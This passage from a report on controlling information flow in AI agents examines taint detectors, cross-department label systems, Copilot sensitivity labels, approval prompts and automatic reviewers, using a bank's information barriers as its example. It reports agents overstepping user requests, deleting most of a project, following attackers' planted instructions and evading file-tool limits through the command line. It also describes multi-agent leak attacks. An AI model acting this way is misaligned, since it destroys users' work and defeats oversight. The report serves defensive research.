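| No flow, but source and output share a topic | 14 | 9 false alarms | 14 false alarms |
| All cases without a flow | 200 | 106 false alarms | 16 false alarms |
| Flow across sessions or agents | 30 | 25 missed | 2 missed |
| Source changes only the choice of action | 40 | 23 missed | 3 missed |
| All cases with a flow | 200 | 92 missed | 13 missed |

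FIDES's 94 false alarms are a small example of label creep, because the detector treated the agent's actions as connected to whatever the agent had read earlier. NeuroTaint avoided nearly all of these false alarms but failed on every case where the source and the output were about the same subject. The bank's compliance officer most needs an answer in such cases, as when an agent opens the takeover memo and then writes about the same company from public prices.

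The comparison probably makes NeuroTaint look better than it is. Cai and colleagues built both the tool and the benchmark, although they fixed the right answers before comparing the detectors. They also set a stricter similarity threshold for "safe-control policies" (0.95 instead of the usual 0.60). If this refers to the cases without a flow, the tool was given information that no firm could provide, because nobody knows in advance which tasks are harmless. FIDES raised no alarm in any of the 80 scenarios for four of the 20 toolkits. Those four account for 40 of its 92 misses, which may reflect how it was set up rather than a limit of labelling.

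TaintBench also follows untrusted text rather than secrets, which affects the results. NeuroTaint detected 93.5% of intended flows in the main test, where the agents ran GPT-4.1-mini, but 54.7% when Cai and colleagues switched to Claude Opus 4.6. The drop was apparently in part because the stronger model refused suspicious instructions, so nothing flowed. A secret such as a takeover memo contains no suspicious instructions, so a stronger model has less reason to ignore it.

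NeuroTaint analyzes runs after they finish, so it can't stop an email from being sent, but it could help a compliance officer establish whether a sent email drew on the memo. In 10 of its 13 misses, the meaning had become too faint to match, mostly after repeated paraphrasing. Deal information that was summarized and then summarized again would be hard to find for the same reason.

### Dropping labels with a known error rate

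*Sightline* is meant for use while the agent is running. It measures how much attention each part of the model gives to each input. Attention is the mechanism by which a language model draws on earlier text as it writes each new word. An input can receive attention without affecting the output, so a small classifier, trained on labelled examples, turns these measurements into a score for whether it did.

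The threshold for that score comes from a method called conformal prediction. Suppose the developers have n past episodes and pick one real flow from each. They sort the n scores from lowest to highest and set the threshold at the k-th lowest, where

k = ⌊α(n + 1)⌋

and α is the miss rate they will accept. The brackets mean rounding down. With 99 flows and α = 5%, k is 5. A flow from a new episode is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so its chance of scoring below the threshold, and wrongly losing its label, is at most 5 in 100.

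In the agent test, Sightline examined 120 tool-call turns from 106 AgentDojo episodes in which a small open model, Qwen3-8B, was under attack. It removed 50.0% of the labels that came from inputs with no effect on the call. The next best method removed 38.3%, and the other six removed at most 15.7%. Sightline's miss rate was 3.9% per episode, within the 5% target. A rule against acting on untrusted text blocked all 34 calls that carried out an attack.

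The two kinds of error have very different consequences for an information barrier. If Sightline keeps a label it should have dropped, the engine stops a harmless report and someone has to review it. Dropping a label it should have kept can let deal information reach the traders unblocked. If 1,000 of the bank's emails drew on restricted files, about 39 would lose the restricted label at a miss rate of 3.9%.

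Removing half of the needless labels removes fewer than half of the false blocks, because a single email can carry several needless labels. For example, an email based on public prices that also picked up restricted labels from three unused files stays blocked until Sightline drops all three.

The guarantee holds only on average and only for work that resembles the calibration examples. A bank that changed its model or gave its agents a new kind of task would have to calibrate again. Some flows are also much harder to detect than others. In a separate test on ordinary model calls, with the overall miss rate set at 5%, Sightline missed 10.1% of the flows behind the model's most confident outputs. These outputs are often short decisions, such as advice to "keep" a share.

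A bank could reasonably let software like this remove "internal" labels, where a mistake does little harm, but require a person to lower a "restricted" label. The bank wouldn't need access to its own model's internals, because Sightline can have an open model read the text that a closed model produced. In tests on ordinary calls, this was about as accurate, on average, as having each model read its own output.

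### Violations split between departments

Tracing influence inside one model doesn't help when the fact that makes an action wrong is recorded only in another department. *Beyond Single-Agent Alignment* (Wu and Gong, 2026) gives the example of a company with a secret project called Titan. A research agent notes in an internal log that it has fixed a bug in the Titan software. A marketing agent tasked with keeping customers informed reads the log and drafts an email to them about the fix. Only the research department's records show that the name Titan must not leave the company.

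Wu and Gong, of the software company Atlassian, prove that no check limited to the marketing department's own facts can reliably detect the problem. The proof works like the argument about Monday's and Tuesday's emails, because the marketing agent would have exactly the same information if Titan were a public product.

Their system, Distributed Sentinel, is one way of providing shared state without putting every department's records in one place. A small checking program sits beside each agent and handles all its messages and tool calls. For Titan, it works like this:

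1. The research agent sends its log entry. Its checking program attaches a signed label that identifies the source record and states that the material is not for outside audiences.
2. The marketing agent reads the entry and proposes an email to customers.
3. The marketing side's program holds the email and asks the research side's program whether material from that record may go outside.
4. The research side answers no, and the marketing side blocks the email.

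The signature prevents another agent from forging or editing the label. The label follows the source rather than the wording, so it stays in place if the marketing agent changes "Titan bug fix" to "recent stability improvements". Wu and Gong prove that no restriction is lost when every output inherits all the labels of its sources, but this rule also causes label creep.

The marketing department learns only that the answer is no. Wu and Gong count this as one bit of information per question and acknowledge that repeated questions could reveal more. At a bank, even one bit may be too much. If a trader's agent asked about fifty companies and got a "no" for only one of them, the trader would have a good idea of which company the next deal involved.

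### What an F1 of 0.95 means

Wu and Gong tested the system on 200 scenarios that they wrote themselves, of which 160 contain a violation and 40 are legitimate. They summarise the results with F1, which combines two measures. Precision is the share of blocked cases that were real violations, and recall is the share of real violations that the system blocked. F1 is their harmonic mean, an average that stays low if either one is low:

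F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

Distributed Sentinel scored 0.95, with a precision of 0.93 and a recall of 0.96. GPT-5.4, judging each action without information from other departments, scored 0.85. A filter that looked for sensitive keywords scored 0.65. The numbers of cases behind these scores give a less flattering picture, especially next to an imaginary system that blocks everything:

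| Method | Violations blocked (of 160) | Legitimate cases blocked (of 40) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distributed Sentinel | 154 | About 11 | 0.95 |
| GPT-5.4 as judge | 118 | 0 | 0.85 |
| Keyword filter | 77 | 0 | 0.65 |
| Block everything | 160 | 40 | 0.89 |

Blocking everything gets a higher F1 score than both alternatives, because four-fifths of the test cases are violations and F1 ignores legitimate cases that a system correctly allows. In a real firm, nearly all messages are legitimate, so false blocks matter far more than they do in this score. Distributed Sentinel blocked more than a quarter of the legitimate cases, while GPT-5.4 and the keyword filter blocked none.

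The legitimate cases were designed to resemble violations, so the system should block a smaller share of legitimate operations in everyday work. In a survey, 24 engineers, developers and compliance officers guessed that this share would be under 2%, but nobody measured it.

Removing parts of the system gives the clearest evidence for passing labels between departments. F1 fell to 0.53 without the signed labels, and was 0.62 with the labels but without the questions between departments. Both scores are well below the score for blocking everything, so the rest of the system contributes little unless information crosses between departments.

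Wu and Gong also ran eight language models on the same scenarios with no enforcement. Each agent knew only its own department's rules. Claude Opus 4.6 went ahead with the fewest violations, 13.8%, and GPT-5.4-mini with the most, 97.5%. With Distributed Sentinel added, the rates ranged from 3.1% to 6.2%.

The agents often had no way of knowing about the rule they broke, so these rates don't measure disobedience. A cautious model did better by declining doubtful tasks, but it may also decline legitimate ones. The exact figures are uncertain too, because the breakdown by type of violation implies a rate of about 4% for Claude Opus 4.6 rather than 13.8%. Still, the wide gap between models is a good reason not to rely on a model's own caution, particularly if the supplier may soon replace the model.

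The step that matches free text to company records is another weak point. The system can't ask about Titan if it doesn't recognise that "the flagship project" means Titan. In a separate test, GPT-5 mini correctly identified both the type of data and the recipient in 15 of 20 examples. Wu and Gong attribute most of the violations that still got through to such mistakes.

### Secrets that no department holds

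Wu and Gong also claim that their system is complete, meaning that it detects every violation that a central system with all the company's records would detect. Their theorem assumes that adding facts never turns a "block" into an "allow", and that every constraint sits in at least one department's records. They conclude that if an action breaks a rule given all the company's records, at least one department's own check will block it.

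This works for Titan, because the research department holds both the name and the restriction. It fails when a secret comes from combining facts, as when the deal team's hotel booking and its request for a company's annual reports together suggest a bid. Suppose the travel department holds the first fact, p, and the research library holds the second, q. The bank wants to block any outside message that reveals both:

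| Records used for the check | Facts available | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Travel department | p | Allow |
| Research library | q | Allow |
| Both together | p and q | Block |

The rule meets the first assumption, since extra facts can only turn "allow" into "block". Yet each department's records alone allow the message, and only the combined records block it. Storing the rule in one department doesn't help if that department lacks the other's fact. The theorem therefore needs the stronger assumption that a single department holds the rule and every fact that triggers it. This assumption excludes secrets formed by combining facts from different departments.

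The signed labels don't solve this problem by themselves. A message based on both records carries both labels, so the engine checks with each department only about its own material, and each correctly approves its release.

In the benchmark, Distributed Sentinel caught 19 of 20 cases in which harmless pieces of data combine into something sensitive, and 19 of 20 in which fragments reveal a whole secret. The published code includes a running risk score and hand-written rules for certain combinations, such as salaries with personal details. The results therefore show that software can catch combinations somebody has thought to list. Wu and Gong leave a more general method for future work.

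Other researchers have studied the same weakness from the attacker's side. *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (2025) describes an attacker who questions several agents in turn. One agent matches customer numbers to names, another lists purchases by customer number, and a third holds insurance claim data. Each agent answers truthfully and reveals only what seems harmless, but together the answers can disclose a named person's state of health.

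Setting a limit for each agent isn't enough either. *Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) considers agents that work in a chain, each using the output of the one before. Let Sᵢ be the sensitive information that agent i holds and Oᵢ its output. A firm could require

I(Oᵢ; Sᵢ) ≤ εᵢ,

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another, and εᵢ is that agent's limit. The paper proves that the chain as a whole can leak considerably more than these separate limits suggest, because later agents reuse and transform what earlier ones produced. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy in agents, concludes that leaks by combination are the kind that checks on individual steps address least.

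The bank would therefore need a shared record of what a recipient has already received from every department. The engine could then apply a rule on p and q before the second fact is sent. The record would itself be very sensitive.

### Simulations, benchmarks and live agents

A simulation is the cheapest of these tests and the best at isolating a cause. Gregory and colleagues ran ten million simulated tasks on each layout and changed only the links, so they can be confident that the links caused the difference. Running that many tasks with live agents would be too expensive. But in the simulation, every label spreads exactly as the researchers assumed, and a real agent's choice of tools might also depend on the layout.

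Unlike a simulation, a benchmark provides real text and a correct answer for each case, so researchers can count misses and false alarms. Its designers also choose the mix of cases, and with some mixes a system that blocks everything can reach an F1 of 0.89. When the same people build the system and the benchmark, the system is likely to suit the problems they had in mind. This applies to both Distributed Sentinel and NeuroTaint, so having an independent team test either one on new cases would be more informative than measuring its score on the original cases more precisely.

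Only a live test can show whether agents still finish their work when a rule withholds information from them. *Maris* reports a small test of this kind, using agents that ran on GPT-4o-mini. In one application, hospital agents chose patients to contact and wrote messages to them. The agents shared a group chat, so the supervising agent received patients' names and phone numbers it did not need. Without enforcement, 75% to 100% of tasks in the hospital application and a travel-booking one broke the privacy rules. With enforcement, none did, and the agents completed every task. The checks took about 5% of the running time.

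Maris makes agents send messages with fixed fields, which avoids most of the difficulty of tracing influence. A rule can then hide the phone-number field from the supervisor and leave the other fields visible. A bank could do the same with client records, but a takeover memo has no single field that contains the secret. Even if the 20 tasks in each application were a fair sample of real work, finding no violations in 20 tasks would be compatible with a true violation rate as high as 14%.

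A bank could run a more useful test on its own agents by inventing some clients and planting a fictitious takeover memo, with a few details that appear nowhere else, in half of the runs. Any report stopped in a run without the memo would be a false block, and any planted detail in a message to the trading desk would be a leak. Comparing the advice in the two sets of runs could also reveal whether the memo influenced the advice even when none of its wording appeared there.

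## What products in use do, and how people handle approvals

Researchers have built engines that can track what an agent has read, but most firms will start with the controls in software they already own. Microsoft 365, which includes Word, Outlook and Teams, is a useful example because it has both information barriers and sensitivity labels, and Microsoft publishes lists of what its AI tools do not yet support.

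### Barriers between groups of staff

In Microsoft 365, an administrator sorts staff into groups, such as deal advisers and traders, and sets which groups may contact each other or share files. The check depends on which people are involved, not on what they or an agent have read before. This works better for staff, whose jobs limit what they see, than for an agent that serves many people and remembers what it learns from each.

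Channel Agent in Teams, an agent of this kind, belongs to one channel, a shared workspace for a team or project. It answers questions from the channel's messages, files and meetings. Microsoft says that Channel Agent does not support information barriers and so might return information that crosses them. Administrators can turn the agent off, and a bank that has to keep reasonable controls on inside information would need to do so for the staff concerned.

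According to Microsoft, the agent won't use a file that the person asking can't open. If other people in the conversation may lack access, the agent asks the requester whether to share the answer anyway. This is an approval gate, but the approver is questionable, because someone who can read a file isn't necessarily allowed to share its contents.

Meetings create a larger gap. When the agent joins a meeting, it writes a summary from the transcript, and users have 24 hours to approve or reject it. If nobody responds, the agent adds the summary to its knowledge and can use it to answer any member of the channel, including people who weren't at the meeting and can't open the transcript. If a meeting touched on an unannounced takeover and everyone missed the notification, the agent could repeat the news the following week. Users can delete the summary later, but that doesn't retract answers the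 agent has already given. Microsoft adds that firms can't stop people from copying those answers or stop another channel's agent from using them.

These details come from a public preview and from documentation that Microsoft often revises. Two of Microsoft's pages also conflict. One says that firms can't use a data loss prevention policy (a rule about where sensitive files may go) to stop Channel Agent from summarising a labelled file. The other says the agent won't use files whose policy forbids AI use. A firm should check the current pages and then test the agent with one of its own files.

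### A running maximum in a shipped product

Microsoft 365's handling of sensitivity labels is much closer to the research designs. Administrators give each label a priority number, and a higher number usually means more sensitive content. Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, shows the highest-priority label among the data used in a chat. When it creates a document from several labelled sources, the document gets the highest-priority label and that label's protection, such as encryption. Microsoft documents the same behaviour for Copilot Cowork, which carries out long tasks across several programs. Keeping the highest label seen so far is the same idea as the high-water mark of 1969.

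When Copilot adds material to an existing document, the document gets the higher of its current label and the inherited one, even if a person chose the current label. If Copilot can't apply the inherited label, for example because the user isn't allowed to change the document's label, it doesn't add the text.

Suppose the bank's reporting agent ran on Cowork and wrote its report in Word from the client's records and the takeover memo. The report would inherit the memo's restricted label. If that label encrypts files so that only the deal team can open them, neither the client nor the traders could read the report, even if they received it. This control protects the file, whereas a sensitivity threshold stops the agent from sending it.

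This arrangement has two weaknesses for a bank. First, users can replace an inherited label, or remove it if the firm doesn't make labels compulsory, so an adviser could lower the label without asking compliance. Second, ranking labels in a single order suits levels of secrecy better than the two sides of an information barrier. If a "deal team" label ranks above a "trading desk" label, a document based on both gets the "deal team" label, and the deal team can then read the trading desk's material. The reader lists in FIDES would limit such a document to people allowed to read both sources.

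Labels also fail to reach Copilot from some places, as Microsoft's list of exceptions shows:

| Source of the information | What happens |
|---|---|
| Messages, site pages and lists in a team or site labelled "Confidential" | They don't take the label of the team or site, so Copilot shows none |
| Teams chats and meetings with protective labels | Copilot doesn't recognise the labels |
| Meeting invitations | The label covers the text but not the date, time or recipients |
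| Data brought in from other systems | Copilot Chat doesn't recognise its labels or encryption |
| Encrypted files whose permissions a user set individually | Copilot can't pass on the label, so the user can't put the content in a new document |
| Files with Double Key Encryption, meant for a firm's most secret data | Copilot can't read them |

In the cases in the first four rows, sensitive information can get through with no label or one that is too low, while those in the last two err towards blocking. The gap for invitations matters because meeting details can help reveal a bid.

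Protections also vary between agents. In Microsoft's table, agents that firms build with Copilot Studio or Foundry get sensitivity labels and data loss prevention, while Facilitator, an agent for meetings, gets only data classification. The audit log for Cowork can include the files it used and their labels, so an investigator could later reconstruct part of a path. None of this documentation gives figures for how often an answer has crossed a barrier or lost a label.

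### What approval prompts ask

Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, examined the public documentation of 21 agent products as of April 2026. Fifteen can pause and ask a person to approve something. Many are coding agents, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Cognition's Devin, and their designs differ in several ways:

| Design choice | Examples |
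|---|---|
| What the person approves | Usually one command or tool call; in Devin, a plan and later the finished code; in Claude Code, also a file edit shown with its changes marked |
| How far an approval reaches | One command, one type of tool call, a whole plan or the rest of the session |
| When the prompt appears | Before every action, when an action matches a dangerous pattern, when it would leave a restricted environment, or when the agent's confidence is low |
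| How the person can answer | Usually yes, no or "always allow"; LangChain also lets the person edit the action |
| What the person sees | Often the raw command; in ChatGPT Actions, little more than a request to allow the action; in a few products, an explanation of the risk |

Amazon's Bedrock Agents, a service for building agents, has two tiers of approval. In the simpler one, user confirmation, a person accepts or rejects the proposed action. In the other, return of control, a person can also change the details or add information before the action runs. At the bank, return of control would let an adviser remove the trading desk from the email and still send the report to the client.

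The most informative prompts, which show marked-up changes or a whole plan, accompany the less common kinds of approval. When the agent asks to run a single command, which is the ordinary case, the person often sees just one line of code. Wang and colleagues list no kind of prompt that summarises what the agent has already read, which is what a reviewer of the bank's email most needs to know.

"Always allow" is the most common way to reduce the number of prompts, but the approval is then no longer tied to a particular object. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a prompt in which Codex asked to replace one word in one file. The user could choose not to be asked again about "sed -i", a command that edits files directly, and that choice would also cover later edits to other files. According to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*, Codex can also limit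 approval for a type of action to the current session.

Wang and colleagues found no product that relied on a language model alone to decide whether an action was safe, and took this as evidence that people are indispensable. But soon afterwards, in April 2026, OpenAI released Auto-review, in which a second agent decides whether Codex may act outside its restricted environment (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026, *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*). In August Anthropic made a similar automatic reviewer the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its plans. When the reviewer blocks an action, it notifies the agent so that the agent can try a safer route. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

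### What 290 reports of damaged files show

Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of coding agents misusing access to files. In 158 of them someone had suffered confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated an attack, and 83 described a weakness that had not yet led to demonstrated harm. Zhong and colleagues assigned each report one or more causes:

| Cause | Reports (of 290) |
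|---|---|
| The model chose a wrong action, ignored an instruction or followed an attacker's | 168 |
| The software around the model failed to prevent the damage | 218 |
| Review by the user failed | 105 |
| – because actions were approved automatically | 80 |
| – because the prompt was uninformative | 31 |

The last two rows add up to more than 105 because some reports involved both problems. Automatic approval mostly means that users had turned the prompts off, often to avoid answering hundreds of them in a session. An uninformative prompt might show only the command "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but can run any code in that file, so even a careful reader couldn't make a sound decision from it.

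Guardrails can also lead people to reduce their protection. One user of Cursor, another coding agent, turned off its deletion protection so that the agent could clear up duplicate files, and it later deleted 90% of the project. In 77 reports, an agent could get around a rule on its file tools by using the command line. An approval gate on the email tool has the same problem when the agent can also send messages through the calendar.

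The reports are good evidence of how things go wrong, but not of how often. Nobody knows how many sessions ran without trouble, how many people had an accident and told nobody, or how many never noticed one. The 97 reports about Claude Code and 28 about Copilot don't show that Claude Code is more dangerous, since the difference may reflect how many people use each product and where they complain. The 105 reports also leave out every case in which a person refused a harmful action and had nothing to report, so they can't establish whether approval prompts prevent more harm than they let through.

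### How often people say yes

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic's earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that reviewers are careless. If 97 out of 100 requests are harmless, a perfect reviewer will approve 97 of them. Trębacz and colleagues give an illustration from inside OpenAI in which 720 of 10,000 actions would have interrupted the user. The automatic reviewer, which can't get tired, approved 713 of them, or 99%.

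Testing reviewers with requests they should refuse is more informative. Anthropic had an outside company hire 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling the testers what the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one approval prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 143 of these commands (13.6%), while the automatic reviewer blocked 937 (89%). The testers refused only six that the automatic reviewer missed, so using both would have blocked 943.

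The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so people guarding their own files might do better. Anthropic also sells the product that the result favours. Still, the gap is very large, and the commands were obviously dangerous. An email that breaches an information barrier would be harder to notice because it can look harmless.

The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This drop fits approval fatigue, in which people stop reading requests because there are so many. It may also be partly a selection effect, since people who never read the prompts would get through 50 of them sooner. Fatigue can't fully explain the missed commands, because most testers missed them even early in a session.

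Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of individual permission requests. Some of those rejections are probably about quality rather than safety, but the gap suggests that people read plans more closely than permission requests.

Other users avoid approval prompts. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks turned off. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of OpenAI's own staff let Codex run any command beginning with "python" without approval, which covers almost any program the agent might write. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than trust. Ten quick approvals may therefore be a poor reason for software to stop requesting approval.

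Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with automatic review. The comparison covers only flagged sessions from accounts that had agreed to share data, so these aren't rates for ordinary use. People also chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

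### A model of a reviewer who gets tired

If attention runs down, sending more actions to a person could make a system less safe. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, works out when this would happen in a simulation. The chance that the reviewer stops a dangerous action after ℓ earlier reviews is

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C)),

where C is the number of requests the reviewer can handle before tiring. With C = 25, the reviewer is perfect for the first 25 requests, stops 60% of dangerous actions after 45, and stops only 20% from 65 onwards.

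Turan applied this to 125 actions by coding agents, having judged that 83 of them needed approval or an outright block. A language model or a fixed rule gave each action a risk score, and every action above a threshold went to the simulated reviewer. Lowering the threshold means that fewer dangerous actions skip review, but it also adds harmless requests that use up attention. The best results came from sending the reviewer only some of the actions:

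| Capacity C | Share of actions reviewed at the best setting | Dangerous actions that got through | The same, with every action reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

This is a model, not a study of people. Turan chose the formula and its numbers, and too much review does harm in the model because Turan assumed that reviewers tire. The simulated reviewer also starts out perfect, whereas Anthropic's testers caught about 17% early in their sessions. The table shows how the trade-off works, but a bank couldn't use it to decide that 64% of its agents' emails should go to a person.

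In the same model, an attacker could get a harmful action approved by hiding it among many harmless ones. With C = 25 and a policy that sends 88% of routine actions for review, 50 harmless actions are enough to give the harmful one a 40% chance of approval. If the policy sends only 26% for review, the attack always fails with fewer than about 100 harmless actions.

Reducing the number of prompts may not be enough. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people without software backgrounds to supervise a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request. One group approved or refused every action. A second group had an automatic reviewer. A third set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something.

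People with standing rules saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18, but their rate of blocking overreach was 20.1 percentage points lower than that of people who decided on every action. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most of the decisions. A person had approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead in this group.

Yan's result suggests that people don't automatically judge well when they have fewer requests to judge. It doesn't refute Turan's model, because eighteen actions may be too few to tire anyone and the three designs differed in several ways. Human approval also looks better in Yan's result than in Anthropic's test, since the people who decided on every action did at least as well as the automatic reviewer.

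### Showing the reviewer what happened earlier

Giving users better information may help more than showing them fewer prompts. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested this on path-dependent violations in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. In their example, a user allows an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and later asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool and recipient are permitted, but the request doesn't show where the file's contents came from.

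Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe, using one of four displays:

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Also the user's original limits and a full log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
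| The same facts, with the relevant steps linked in one statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from adding information. Linking the steps seemed to help further, but the effect is uncertain with 20 people per display. After adjustment, unsafe approvals were 7.9 percentage points lower with the linked version than with the log (95% interval: 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher). When the violation depended on several intermediate steps, both groups approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests.

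These volunteers did much better than Anthropic's testers, perhaps partly because half of the requests they reviewed were unsafe, which soon gave them reason to be suspicious. A bank's reviewer might see one unsafe request in a thousand. Even with the best display, the volunteers approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests, so a bank shouldn't rely on a reviewer to enforce a barrier that a fixed rule can enforce.

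This kind of display would also be a problem for the bank, because a prompt stating that the agent opened a restricted deal memo would reveal the deal to the client's adviser. The approval request would have to go to someone allowed to know about the deal, such as a compliance officer, and the adviser should see only that the email is on hold.

### When asking a person is worth it

The best argument for frequent approval is that, as Wang and colleagues point out, some decisions depend on facts the user never wrote down, which even a more capable model won't have. Anthropic's tests of its automatic reviewer support this. The reviewer missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer detected the danger but wrongly classified something the user had said as consent. For example, a user who asks an agent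 to "clean up" a proposed code change hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the shared history, and asking the user would settle the question.

In the design that Anthropic described, its reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not what the tools returned. This stops instructions planted in a web page or file from influencing the reviewer. But it also means the reviewer can't distinguish a search that returned the takeover memo from any other search, so it couldn't replace an engine that records labels to enforce information barriers. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

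But every unnecessary question takes time, may make the next answer less careful and gives people a reason to turn the prompts off. If they do, their judgement can no longer catch anything. The sensible compromise is to enforce barriers and other firm limits with fixed rules, and to ask people only where their knowledge could change the answer.

Some approvals can also wait until the work is finished. Zhong and colleagues built a file system, YoloFS, that holds an agent's changes in a separate area until the user reviews them together. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded 99% of the time, as often as before, with fewer interruptions. YoloFS still asks before an agent reads a sensitive file, because nobody can undo a read. The bank's agent can likewise write and rewrite a report without asking anyone, but checks have to come before it opens a deal file, sends an email or makes a payment.
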